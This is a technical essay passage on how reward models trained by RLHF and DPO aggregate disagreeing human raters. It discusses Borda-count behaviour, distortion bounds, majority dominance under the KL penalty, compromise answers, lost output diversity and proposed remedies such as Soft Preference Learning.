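### How far the theorem applies to real reward models

The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and scores that can be set independently for each answer. With limited data, chance adds errors to the ranking. If developers sample some answers more often than others, the fitted scores still follow a Borda count that gives more weight to wins against those answers.

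The assumption of free scores is the least realistic, since a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Imagine a crude one that can only score answers in proportion to their length. Suppose every rater puts a 100-word answer first, a 10-word answer second and a 20-word answer third. Most of these comparisons favor the longer answer, so the best fit scores longer answers higher and puts the 20-word answer above the 10-word one, though every rater preferred the reverse. The Borda count would never reverse a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such failures are possible whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and in some richer classes of model as well. The proofs show that a fitted reward can contradict its raters even when they all agree, but not how often a large neural network would do so.

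In a small experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores followed the theorem. The "answers" were numbers from 0 to 1. A number *a* below 0.8 had a value of *a*, while a higher number had a value of either 2*a* or zero with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. Expected utility therefore equals *a* throughout the range. The Borda count drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold, because numbers above it rank last half the time. The learned scores closely matched the Borda count rather than expected utility.

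The theorem also covers direct preference optimization. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough data, the scores implied by the trained model's probabilities have the same Borda ordering.

Developers commonly replace the raters' individual verdicts with the majority's before fitting, which changes the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of the others they beat by majority vote. In the example with three groups, A would come first because it beats both other answers. Expected utility also puts A first in this example, but in general, using only the majority's verdict discards still more information, because a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

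### Why "averaging" misleads

People sometimes describe a fitted reward as the average of what its raters want. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that makes clear what it averages:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F_z\big(u(a,z)\big)\big],\qquad \bar u(a)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[u(a,z)\big]$$

Here *u*(*a*, *z*) is the value of answer *a* to rater *z*, and *F_z* converts that value into the share of all answers that the rater values less, with ties counting half. Expected utility, *ū*(*a*), averages the values across raters, while the Borda count averages the shares, which depend only on each rater's ranking of the answers. If the first group in the table valued A at 1,000 instead of 10, the expected utility of A would rise from 6 to 600, but its Borda count would stay at 0.57.

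A version of the Pell Grant example with numbers shows who loses from this. Suppose that 80% of the students who rate a college-admissions chatbot are well off and lose 0.1 when an answer includes a paragraph about the grant. The other 20% are poor and gain 5. The average gain from including the paragraph is

$$0.8\times(-0.1)+0.2\times 5=0.92$$

If every student picks the answer that suits them better, the answer with the paragraph wins 20% of the comparisons. The fitted reward is then higher for the answer without it by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the poorer students gained 5,000 instead of 5, the labels would be the same, and so would the fitted reward.

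This conclusion depends on raters always picking the answer they prefer. Suppose instead that each student chooses with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry formula. The well-off students barely care, so they pick the answer with the paragraph 47.5% of the time, while the poorer students pick it 99.3% of the time. That answer now wins about 58% of the comparisons, so the reward favors including the paragraph. The data now reflect strength of preference because students who barely care choose almost at random.

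The fitted reward only partly reflects how much the students have at stake, though. Including the paragraph raises expected utility if more than about 2% of the students are poor, but it raises the fitted reward only if more than about 5% are. Randomness in the raters' choices also stops helping when everyone's stakes are high. If the well-off students lost 1 and the poorer students gained 50, the paragraph would win about 42% of comparisons, so the fitted reward would be higher without it, even though including it would produce an average gain of 9.2.

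Real raters are somewhere between these extremes. The people who repeated their comparisons after three days were somewhat more consistent when their first preference was strong, so consistency is some evidence of a strong preference. But it can have other causes. A well-off student might reject the paragraph every time because of a settled dislike of long answers, and this would harm almost no one except the poorer students.

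Ignoring strength of preference also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A small group that very strongly wanted help with something harmful could dominate an average of utilities, but it has only its share of the votes in a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues add that Borda count favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrower majority loves. The widely acceptable answers could be seen as a consensus or as bland.

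The Borda count is open to a different kind of abuse, in which raters gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins 7 of their one-to-one comparisons, A wins 6 and C wins 2, so B comes first. If the three supporters of A pretend to prefer C to B, B falls to 4 wins, C rises to 5, and A comes first with 6. Few paid raters have both the motive and the knowledge of other people's votes to do this, but an organized group of users sending feedback on a public chatbot might.

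### When comparisons reveal expected utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches expected utility if raters' residuals are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and if even a small difference in average value shifts the odds of winning. A residual is a rater's value for an answer minus the average value of that answer. For example, suppose raters' values for each answer form a bell curve around its average, with the same width for every answer. The chance that one answer beats another then depends only on the difference between their averages, so the answer with the higher average is also more likely to beat any third answer.

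The Pell Grant example violates the condition. If leaving the paragraph out is worth 0 to everyone, that answer has no residuals, while the residuals for including it are 4.08 for the poorer students and −1.02 for the rest. Disputes over values will often violate the condition too, because the people who like a frank answer may be the same people who dislike a flattering one, and then the residuals aren't independent. The condition describes careless raters, or raters with idiosyncratic tastes, better than it describes opposed camps. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the rankings can still match when it fails.

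No method of fitting a reward to comparisons alone can always identify the answer with the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations, in both of which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, answer B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Each answer wins half the comparisons in both populations, so however many comparisons a method uses, it must give the same result for both populations, and that result is wrong for at least one of them.

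Randomness in the raters' choices doesn't remove this difficulty either. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to every continuous model of how people choose, if the labels are anonymous. For example, if a fifth of raters gain 5 from an answer and the rest lose about 0.504, Bradley–Terry raters choose it half the time overall, although the average gain is about 0.6. An indifferent population would produce the same data. The logistic curve flattens at its ends, so strong preferences change the win rate less than in proportion to their size. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem would vanish only if the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with its advantage.

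A 50–50 split in anonymous data can come from raters who don't care or from two groups with strong, opposing preferences. Similarly, an even split in a model's replies can come from indifference or conflict.

Developers could resolve much of this ambiguity by recording who gave each label. If they asked the same person about the same pair twice, indifferent raters would repeat their choice about half the time, and raters with a firm preference would nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify which types of rater a population contains and in what proportions. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can provide similar information, as can measuring how long they take to decide.

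Another option is to ask raters for numerical ratings. A model fitted to these by minimizing squared error converges on the average rating, which is the expected utility if the ratings are accurate. But people use scales differently, and the PRISM ratings show that even one person may not use a scale consistently.

Knowing the raters' types doesn't always let developers use all of their feedback. Shirali and colleagues consider developers who have feedback on every pair from every type of rater and want to train the language model directly, without reward models. They find a loss that leads to the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that any loss with this guarantee must ignore the rest. To learn from the disagreements, developers would have to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores,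 which takes more work.

All of this assumes that average utility is the right target. Shirali and colleagues defend it by showing that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks answers the same way under every set of rewards that fits the choice data. This result rules out popular alternatives such as maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group. They then weight people equally, which gives the average. Their argument is a good reason to prefer averages if the ranking has to come from choice data, but someone who thinks a chatbot should prioritize the people it serves worst could reply that the data are inadequate. Another difficulty is that the Bradley–Terry formula measures utility by how reliably a person chooses, so it treats a decisive person as having more at stake.

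### How the sampled answers change the ranking

Unlike its expected utility, an answer's Borda count depends on which other answers developers happen to show to raters, because the answer is scored by comparison with them. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups and three answers.

| Answer | Value to group A | Value to group B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
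| *y*₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| *y*₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The raters in this example choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Between *y*₁ and *y*₂, group A picks *y*₁ with probability σ(5), or 99.3%, and group B picks it with probability σ(−6), or 0.2%. Averaged over the two groups, *y*₁ wins 49.8% of the time. By the same calculation, *y*₁ beats *y*₃ 57.5% of the time and *y*₂ beats *y*₃ 52.0% of the time. So raters choose *y*₂ slightly more often than *y*₁ in a direct comparison, but *y*₁ beats *y*₃ more often than *y*₂ does.

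Whether *y*₁ or *y*₂ ranks first depends on how often *y*₃ appears. If *y*₃ makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two share the rest equally, *y*₁ wins 50.05% of its comparisons and *y*₂ wins 50.14%. At 4%, the figures are 50.20% and 50.18%, so *y*₁ moves ahead. The order changes at about 3.7%, even though the raters' preferences stay the same, and it would still change with unlimited data.

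The reversal is small, because the fitted scores of *y*₁ and *y*₂ are almost equal on both sides of it. When *y*₃ has a 2% share, they differ by about 0.004, which would barely affect the trained model even with a small KL penalty of β = 0.1. The larger failure is that the reward scores the two answers almost equally, although *y*₂ is worth half a point more on average. When all three answers are sampled equally often, *y*₁ has a clearer lead, winning 52.4% of its comparisons while *y*₂ wins 50.7%. With the same sampling, if raters choose more randomly because every difference in value is halved, *y*₂ scores higher again.

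Developers can change the sampling by accident. They usually get candidate answers from a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of one reply and only one version of another. Adding paraphrases of *y*₃ to the pool raises its share, as in the example. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others and more to unusual ones. This keeps the scores stable when near-duplicates appear, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity. Two replies to a poet might share nearly all their words and differ only over whether she should send the poem.

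To test whether the problem arises with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided the respondents by political leaning and estimated how much each group valued each response. The Borda count with uniform sampling ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. Modestly changing how often each response appeared as an opponent also changed the Borda winner. Shirali and colleagues found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. The evidence is indirect because respondents described their own plans rather than comparing chatbot answers, and the estimated rewards depend on an assumed model of choice.

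### How much average utility people can lose

A wrong ranking matters little if the answers are almost equally good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the lost utility with a ratio called distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

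In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a rater picks *a* over *b* with probability σ(κ(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))). κ measures how consistently raters pick the answer with the higher utility. The papers in this debate write it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. When κ is 10, a rater picks an answer that is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time and one that is better by 1 almost always.

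If each rater supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This floor is about 1.08 when κ is 1, 2.5 when κ is 5, and 5 when κ is 10. More decisive raters raise it because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

The proof uses a population much like the students in the Pell Grant example. Let κ be 10, and suppose that 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With these shares, every comparison comes out 50–50, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special answer. Its average utility is about 0.048, while that of any other answer is about 0.0095, so a method that can only guess loses a factor of 5 in average utility.

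RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher than the floor. Without a KL penalty, the policy settles on the Borda winner, and its worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to κ and at most in proportion to κ². Nash learning from human feedback reaches the floor exactly. Instead of using scores, it looks for a mix of answers that no other allowed mix beats, on average, in direct comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues found a much larger loss when the policy has to stay close to the reference policy, as it does in practice. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with κ. Their proof uses three answers, which we can illustrate with κ = 10. Suppose two people in every 10,000 value B at 1 and the other answers at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The average utility of A is about 500 times that of B. Both nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often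 because a few people prefer it to C. If almost all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward gives B a higher score than A. If the reference policy also hardly ever produces C, staying close to it rules C out, and training favors B over A.

For this to happen, C has to appear about 21,000 times as often in the comparisons as A or B does, but the reference policy must almost never produce it. Milder versions of this example do less harm. If B's supporters make up 1% of the population, C needs to appear only about 90 times as often, but A is then only about 10 times better than B. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged that their proof relied on this mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy, and they left open what happens when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. They also showed that the distortion has no limit if developers sample the two answers in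 a pair in a correlated way.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab from the original team, addresses the open case. It analyzes a version of RLHF that caps the reward, and finds that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the sampled answers and the reference policy and is not a fundamental property of the method. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to κ*B*, where *B* is a limit on the logarithm of that mismatch, so even a large mismatch has a moderate effect. With no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to κ, which is the best any method can do up to a constant factor. The subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and a plain-language summary of the paper concludes that RLHF doesn't usually fail just because users have diverse preferences.

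The reply argues persuasively that the exponential loss requires an extraordinary dataset. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's recent answers should be close to the favorable case, while those who reuse a public dataset of other models' answers may not be. But "decent" still allows for real losses. A distortion proportional to κ gets worse as raters become more decisive, and the constant factor could matter to the people who use the model. The reply also does not change the floor on distortion, so an alignment method that sees one anonymous comparison per person can still miss an answer that is five times better when κ is 10. Not all critics have accepted the defense. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) still say that RLHF has poor guarantees and largely sidesteps the question of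 how to combine people's preferences.

A test with real ratings suggests that typical losses are much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so that group got about 78% of what its own best fixed choice would have given it. A method given each person's group memberships reduced this distortion to 1.08. Losses may well be larger elsewhere, because coffee is a matter of taste and a chatbot could write far more than four replies.

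The improvement came from revealing some of the hidden context. Brodkey and colleagues observe that chatbots with user accounts often have such context from saved settings or memories of earlier conversations. In their simplest example, half the users value one reply at 1 and another at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that can tell the users apart achieves 1. They prove that one policy can match the best possible distortion for many overlapping groups at once, and that the distortion within a group approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favorite answer that the policy is allowed to give. Revealing context works when users disagree about taste, but not when their values clash.

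### One ordering, whoever disagreed

A fitted reward always puts the answers to a given prompt in one consistent order, even when most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. It can still be unfair, wasteful and sensitive to chance variation in sampling.

A fitted reward can rank answers in an order that no rater holds. In the example with groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, the groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A, respectively, while the fitted reward ranks them B, A, C. Gölz and colleagues call the person whose preferences such a reward describes a "mythical user". This imaginary person has a definite, if mild, preference for B over A and isn't torn between the groups.

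The raters' disagreement makes the fit worse in that example. The reward predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. A developer who still has the comparisons can see this error, but the scores alone don't show it. When there are only two answers, there is no error, because one difference in scores can reproduce any win rate exactly.

Standard fitting never produces a reward that ranks the same prompt's answers in two conflicting ways, so disagreement among raters can't cause conflict within a model in that way. If a language model acquires both sides' dispositions, they must come from somewhere else. The reward may match different groups' preferences on different prompts, since the theorem applies to each prompt's ranking separately. Or the network may reach high-scoring answers through several tendencies it had before preference training.

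## Compromise and majority dominance in the trained model

The fitted reward gives each answer to a prompt a score *r*, and training reweights the answer's old probability by exp(*r*/β). The same scores can therefore lead to a compromise between groups of raters or to answers that clearly favor one group, depending on which answers the model can produce and how small β is.

### A compromise that few people want

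Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the middle option wins. Three equal-sized groups of raters compare summaries of three lengths. Group A strongly prefers long summaries, group B strongly prefers short ones, and group C slightly prefers medium ones.

| Length | Value to group A | Value to group B | Value to group C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
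| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average value. If the raters choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, group A picks medium over long only 4.7% of the time, but groups B and C each pick it 73.1% of the time:

$$P(\text{medium}\succ\text{long})=\frac{\sigma(-3)+\sigma(1)+\sigma(1)}{3}\approx 0.503$$

Medium beats short at the same rate, and short ties with long. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest fitted reward.

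Medium's lead is only about 0.013 points, so whether the effect is noticeable depends on β. If the model wrote each length equally often before training, medium's share rises from 33% to 36% with β = 0.1, and to 64% with β = 0.01.

The compromise is much stronger when raters always pick the summary they value more. Medium then wins 67% of its comparisons with each of the others, and its lead grows to ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the model writes medium summaries 99.8% of the time. Medium can dominate even when few raters like it best. Suppose 49% of raters want long summaries, 49% want short ones, both groups put medium second, and the other 2% want medium and don't care about the rest. Medium beats each alternative by 51 to 49, and with β = 0.01 the model chooses it about 96% of the time.

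A reward equal to the average value would have the opposite effect. With β = 0.1, the model would write long and short summaries about 49% of the time each and medium ones less than 2% of the time.

Whether medium is a settlement depends on what the groups would accept instead. One alternative is to toss a coin between long and short. To groups A and B, the coin toss is worth 2 on average and a medium summary is worth 1, so two of the three groups would rather toss the coin. If medium were worth 3 to both groups, they would prefer it to the coin toss, and it would be a reasonable settlement. But decisive raters would give the same labels in both cases, because medium is still their second choice, so the fitted reward can't be used to tell a settlement from an artifact of ranking.

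The choice of answers shown to raters can also change the winner, as in the electric-vehicle survey, but it usually doesn't. When Shirali and colleagues varied the sampling for 1,519 Pew survey questions, the Borda ranking changed for 306 of them and the top response for 136.

Compromise also requires a middle answer that the model can give. Suppose medium summaries score 0.7, long ones 0.1 and short ones 0, and β is 0.1. If the reference policy wrote all three lengths equally often, the trained model will write medium summaries 99.7% of the time. If the reference policy never wrote medium summaries, the trained model will write long ones 73% of the time and short ones 27%. Reducing β to 0.01 in this second case makes nearly all of them long.

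A model can compromise on length by writing a medium-length response. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the samples that Zhang and colleagues read by hand, so such compromises are probably common. But when a poet asks whether to send off a poem today, there is no answer halfway between yes and no, although the model can be vague.

Two experiments by Shirali and colleagues support the example. In a simulation with 40 possible answers arranged in a circle, three groups had favorites ten steps apart. The policy with the highest average reward would have favored answers near the two outer groups' favorites, but DPO favored answers in the middle. In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B language model on labels from simulated raters who liked long, short or mid-length conversations. The DPO-trained model's ranking agreed with the average reward on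 67.4% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types of rater agreed on raised this to 71.7%. This experiment measured how the model ranked existing answers, so it doesn't show what length the model would write.

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

With two answers, there is no middle option, and the result depends on the size of the majority. Let *p* be the share of comparisons that *y* wins against *y*′. The fitted reward gives *y* a lead of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

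$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The probability of each answer is therefore proportional to its reference probability times its vote share raised to the power 1/β. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state the result in this form and report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100.

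If 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by 4¹⁰, or about a million. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training will afterward give the minority's answer about once in a million replies. The next table shows how often such a model gives the majority's answer.

| Share of raters in the majority | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
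| 50% (even split) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse.

A majority can dominate even when its preference is weak. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people value one answer at 1, the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10, and everyone values its rival at 0.5. The first answer has an average value of only −0.1, but Bradley–Terry raters still choose it 56% of the time. With β = 0.1, a model that had no prior leaning would give it 92% of the time.

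The formula extends to several answers if a single Bradley–Terry model describes all the choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. With β = 0.1 and a model that was initially equally likely to recommend each policy, the trained model would recommend one of the three less popular policies about once in 23,000 replies, although 45% of people prefer one of them.

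The summary-length example breaks that assumption. Each length is the favorite of a third of the raters, so the extended formula predicts that training would leave the model's habits unchanged, but with decisive raters, training makes nearly every summary medium-length. Majority dominance is therefore not the only possible outcome when β is small, because an answer that most people rank second can beat the answers they rank first.

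### When raters divide evenly

If *p* is exactly one half, the factor (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β) equals 1 for every β, so evenly split raters leave the model's earlier habits unchanged, however weak the KL penalty. A model that encouraged poets three times out of four before preference training would still do so afterward. That rate reflects neither side of the raters' dispute, though an observer might mistake it for a judgment in favor of encouragement, or for a conflict that is usually resolved that way.

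The reference policy's existing tendencies can also outweigh a narrow majority of raters. Suppose 51% of raters prefer frankness, but the reference policy gives the encouraging reply 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the two influences almost cancel, and the trained model gives each reply about half the time. With β = 0.01, it gives the frank reply about 97% of the time.

A finite sample from an evenly divided population will split exactly evenly only by luck. In 100 comparisons, one answer will win at least 55 about 37% of the time. Training on a 55–45 result with β = 0.1 would make a previously neutral model choose the winning answer 88% of the time. A reward model learns from many similar prompts at once, which should reduce such errors. Still, when β is very small, the chance makeup of the sample can lead a model to take a confident position on a question that divides people evenly.

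### Lost variety in real models

These formulas describe ideal policies, but real models do lose variety. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. It frequently reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Few raters are likely to have cared whether the doctor was named Amelia, so training probably produced this uniformity by amplifying trivial differences in score.

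Preference training doesn't cause all of the loss. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason before answering lost 62% of the original variety during supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% during DPO. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% and 23%. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. The reasoning model had learned from the outputs of just two other models, which may explain why it lost so much before preference training.

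*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that the loss of variety in output after post-training can get worse as models get larger. But uniform output is weak evidence that training favored the majority where raters disagreed, because narrow training examples can also produce it.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a controlled experiment on what happens to the view that loses. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts personal choice first and one that puts the group first. They trained separate copies of three models toward each side of six such cultural divides. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favored side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from training.

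As training continued, the models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. On most of the questions where they failed to do this, they also couldn't identify which answer expressed the other view, so most of the failures weren't refusals. Some copies could still argue for that view in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions, but this ability declined later.

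If the losing view is no longer available to the model, it can't be one side of an internal conflict. The loss may be shallow, though. Dierking and colleagues took copies of Llama-3.1 that could hardly identify or follow the losing view and trained them briefly to match answers to views. Both abilities rose to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recovery was probably too quick for the models to have learned the losing view from scratch. But the instructions for the two tasks had similar wording, so part of the improvement may have come from practice with that format. The training labels in the main experiment were also one-sided, so it shows what strong pressure toward one view can do, not how disagreement among raters affects a model.

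### Several acceptable answers, one winner

Pairwise comparisons can make one answer dominant even when raters have no real dispute. A person asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Many raters might accept both answers, but a pairwise comparison requires them to choose one. If 60% choose 1957, a model with β = 0.1 that was initially neutral between the two answers will say 1957 98% of the time.

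Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let raters accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysian raters judged answers to 107 prompts on locally contested topics. Each prompt had three answers and three raters. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had the support of two or more raters. A method that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others.

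Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted every answer with that probability regardless of content, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test, close to the observed 79%. The result therefore shows that participants were often willing to accept more than one answer, but not that particular answers had supporters the labels missed. Chua and colleagues give some evidence of such support in the participants' written reasons, such as a preference for a reply that explained the tension between the national language and office customs. They did not train a model, so the study concerns only what the labels leave out.

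One remedy for majority dominance is to train on every vote. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 366 Indonesian questions with five votes each. On 72 of the questions, two answers tied for the most votes. The developers made each vote a separate training example, so an answer with three votes counted three times as much as an answer with one. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.5%, but they also shuffled the order of the options, which may account for some of the gain. Training on votes this way teaches a model their proportions, whereas preference training with a small β exaggerates them.

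Majority labels can also make a model too confident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports this for classifiers that separate hateful from merely offensive posts. The paper tested one dataset and one family of models, so it suggests only as a hypothesis that reward models may have the same problem. In a two-to-one vote, the dissenting rater may also just have misread the post.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how a single reward model treats different groups. They simulated three groups of 20 raters: one preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts, following their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. A reward model fitted to all the training data predicted held-out choices correctly 56.2% of the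 time for one group, 41.2% for another and 40.3% for the third. When the researchers sorted the data into three clusters and fitted a model to each, the figures rose to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%.

Gopinadh and colleagues call the first group the majority and the other two minorities, but all three were the same size, so the experiment can't show that larger groups dominate. The single model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers held out a quarter of the data, roughly 80 comparisons per group, so chance alone could shift each group's figure by several points. The experiment suggests that separating incompatible preferences makes them easier to predict. But the raters were simulated with programmed preferences, and real people may not divide into three neat groups. The researchers also didn't train a policy. Their raters wanted short, long and intermediate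 answers, much as in the summary-length example, so a trained model might have settled on the intermediate ones.

### Proportional output and the lottery

Slocum and colleagues attribute the exaggeration of majorities to the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one setting. It keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and it keeps the policy's probabilities spread out. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own setting:

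$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy *H*(π) is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy *H*(π, π_ref) is high when the policy favors answers that the reference policy rarely gave. If α equals β, the two terms add up to the usual penalty. With two answers, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

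When α is 1, Soft Preference Learning no longer raises the vote shares to a high power. If the reference policy was neutral, an 80–20 split among raters produces an 80–20 split in the output. The reference policy's preferences also have less influence. If it favored the minority's answer three to one and β is 0.1, the output is about 78–22. If raters were evenly divided, ordinary training would preserve that three-to-one preference, but Soft Preference Learning with these settings would reduce it to about 53–47.

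To test the method, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared three measures of quality with three measures of variety. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next word. Soft Preference Learning gave a better tradeoff between quality and variety than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine combinations, and it beat more refined sampling methods in six.

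They also collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had an AI judge score how far each response agreed. With α set to twice β, the scores varied more than under ordinary DPO. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.4 produced a similar spread but made some of the text gibberish.

Variety helped with hard mathematics too, because a less popular method sometimes works. A model trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 58% of hard grade-school problems when given 128 attempts at each, compared with 49% for ordinary DPO and 54% for DPO at a slightly higher temperature. Ordinary DPO was better with a single attempt and on most of the easier problems. These experiments show that Soft Preference Learning increases useful variety, but they don't test whether each opinion's share of the output matches its share in a population.

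Slocum and colleagues got the best results in practice with α between β and 1, short of full proportionality, and suggest that errors in the labels may be the reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the data for their chat experiment, and much of this disagreement may be random. If a fifth of raters choose a wrong answer by mistake, a proportional model will give the wrong answer a fifth of the time. Exaggerating the majority helps in such cases because it removes the noise.

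Dierking and colleagues let developers choose the mix of views in a model's answers instead of taking it from the votes. Their objective adds a penalty when the mix departs from the chosen target. In theory, this changes how often each view appears but not the relative probabilities of answers that express the same view. A view included in the target never disappears completely, however small the KL penalty becomes. In two preliminary tests, a model learned to favor one side of a rewarded question while its answers on a different question moved closer to the target mix.

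A model that gives the majority's answer 80% of the time and the minority's 20% would reproduce the raters' disagreement in its output, but choosing randomly between answers is not by itself internal conflict. For the same reward and β, the ideal policy under Soft Preference Learning ranks answers in the same order as the ideal policy under the ordinary method, and differs only in spreading probability more evenly among them. If a more even spread were enough to create conflict, developers could put almost any model in conflict by raising its temperature.

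Random output doesn't rule out conflict either. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 still produced answers that contradicted one another on PRISM, the set of contested conversations, even though the answers' wording had become similar. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or was incoherent.

A model that picks each group's answer at random, in proportion to the group's size, satisfies fewer requests than one that always follows the majority. Suppose users divide 80–20, like the raters, and each wants only their own group's answer. Always following the majority satisfies 80% of requests. The proportional model satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, because it often gives people the other group's answer. Minority users still benefit from it, since they get the answer they want a fifth of the time instead of never.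 If the prompt revealed which group a user belonged to, the model could satisfy everyone without randomness.

Dierking and colleagues apply their target across many prompts, so a model can meet it without giving different answers to the same question. It might consistently side with personal choice on some questions and with the group on others. Its answers as a whole would then reflect both views, although it would have a settled answer to each question.

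## Whether a reward model keeps a record of the disagreement

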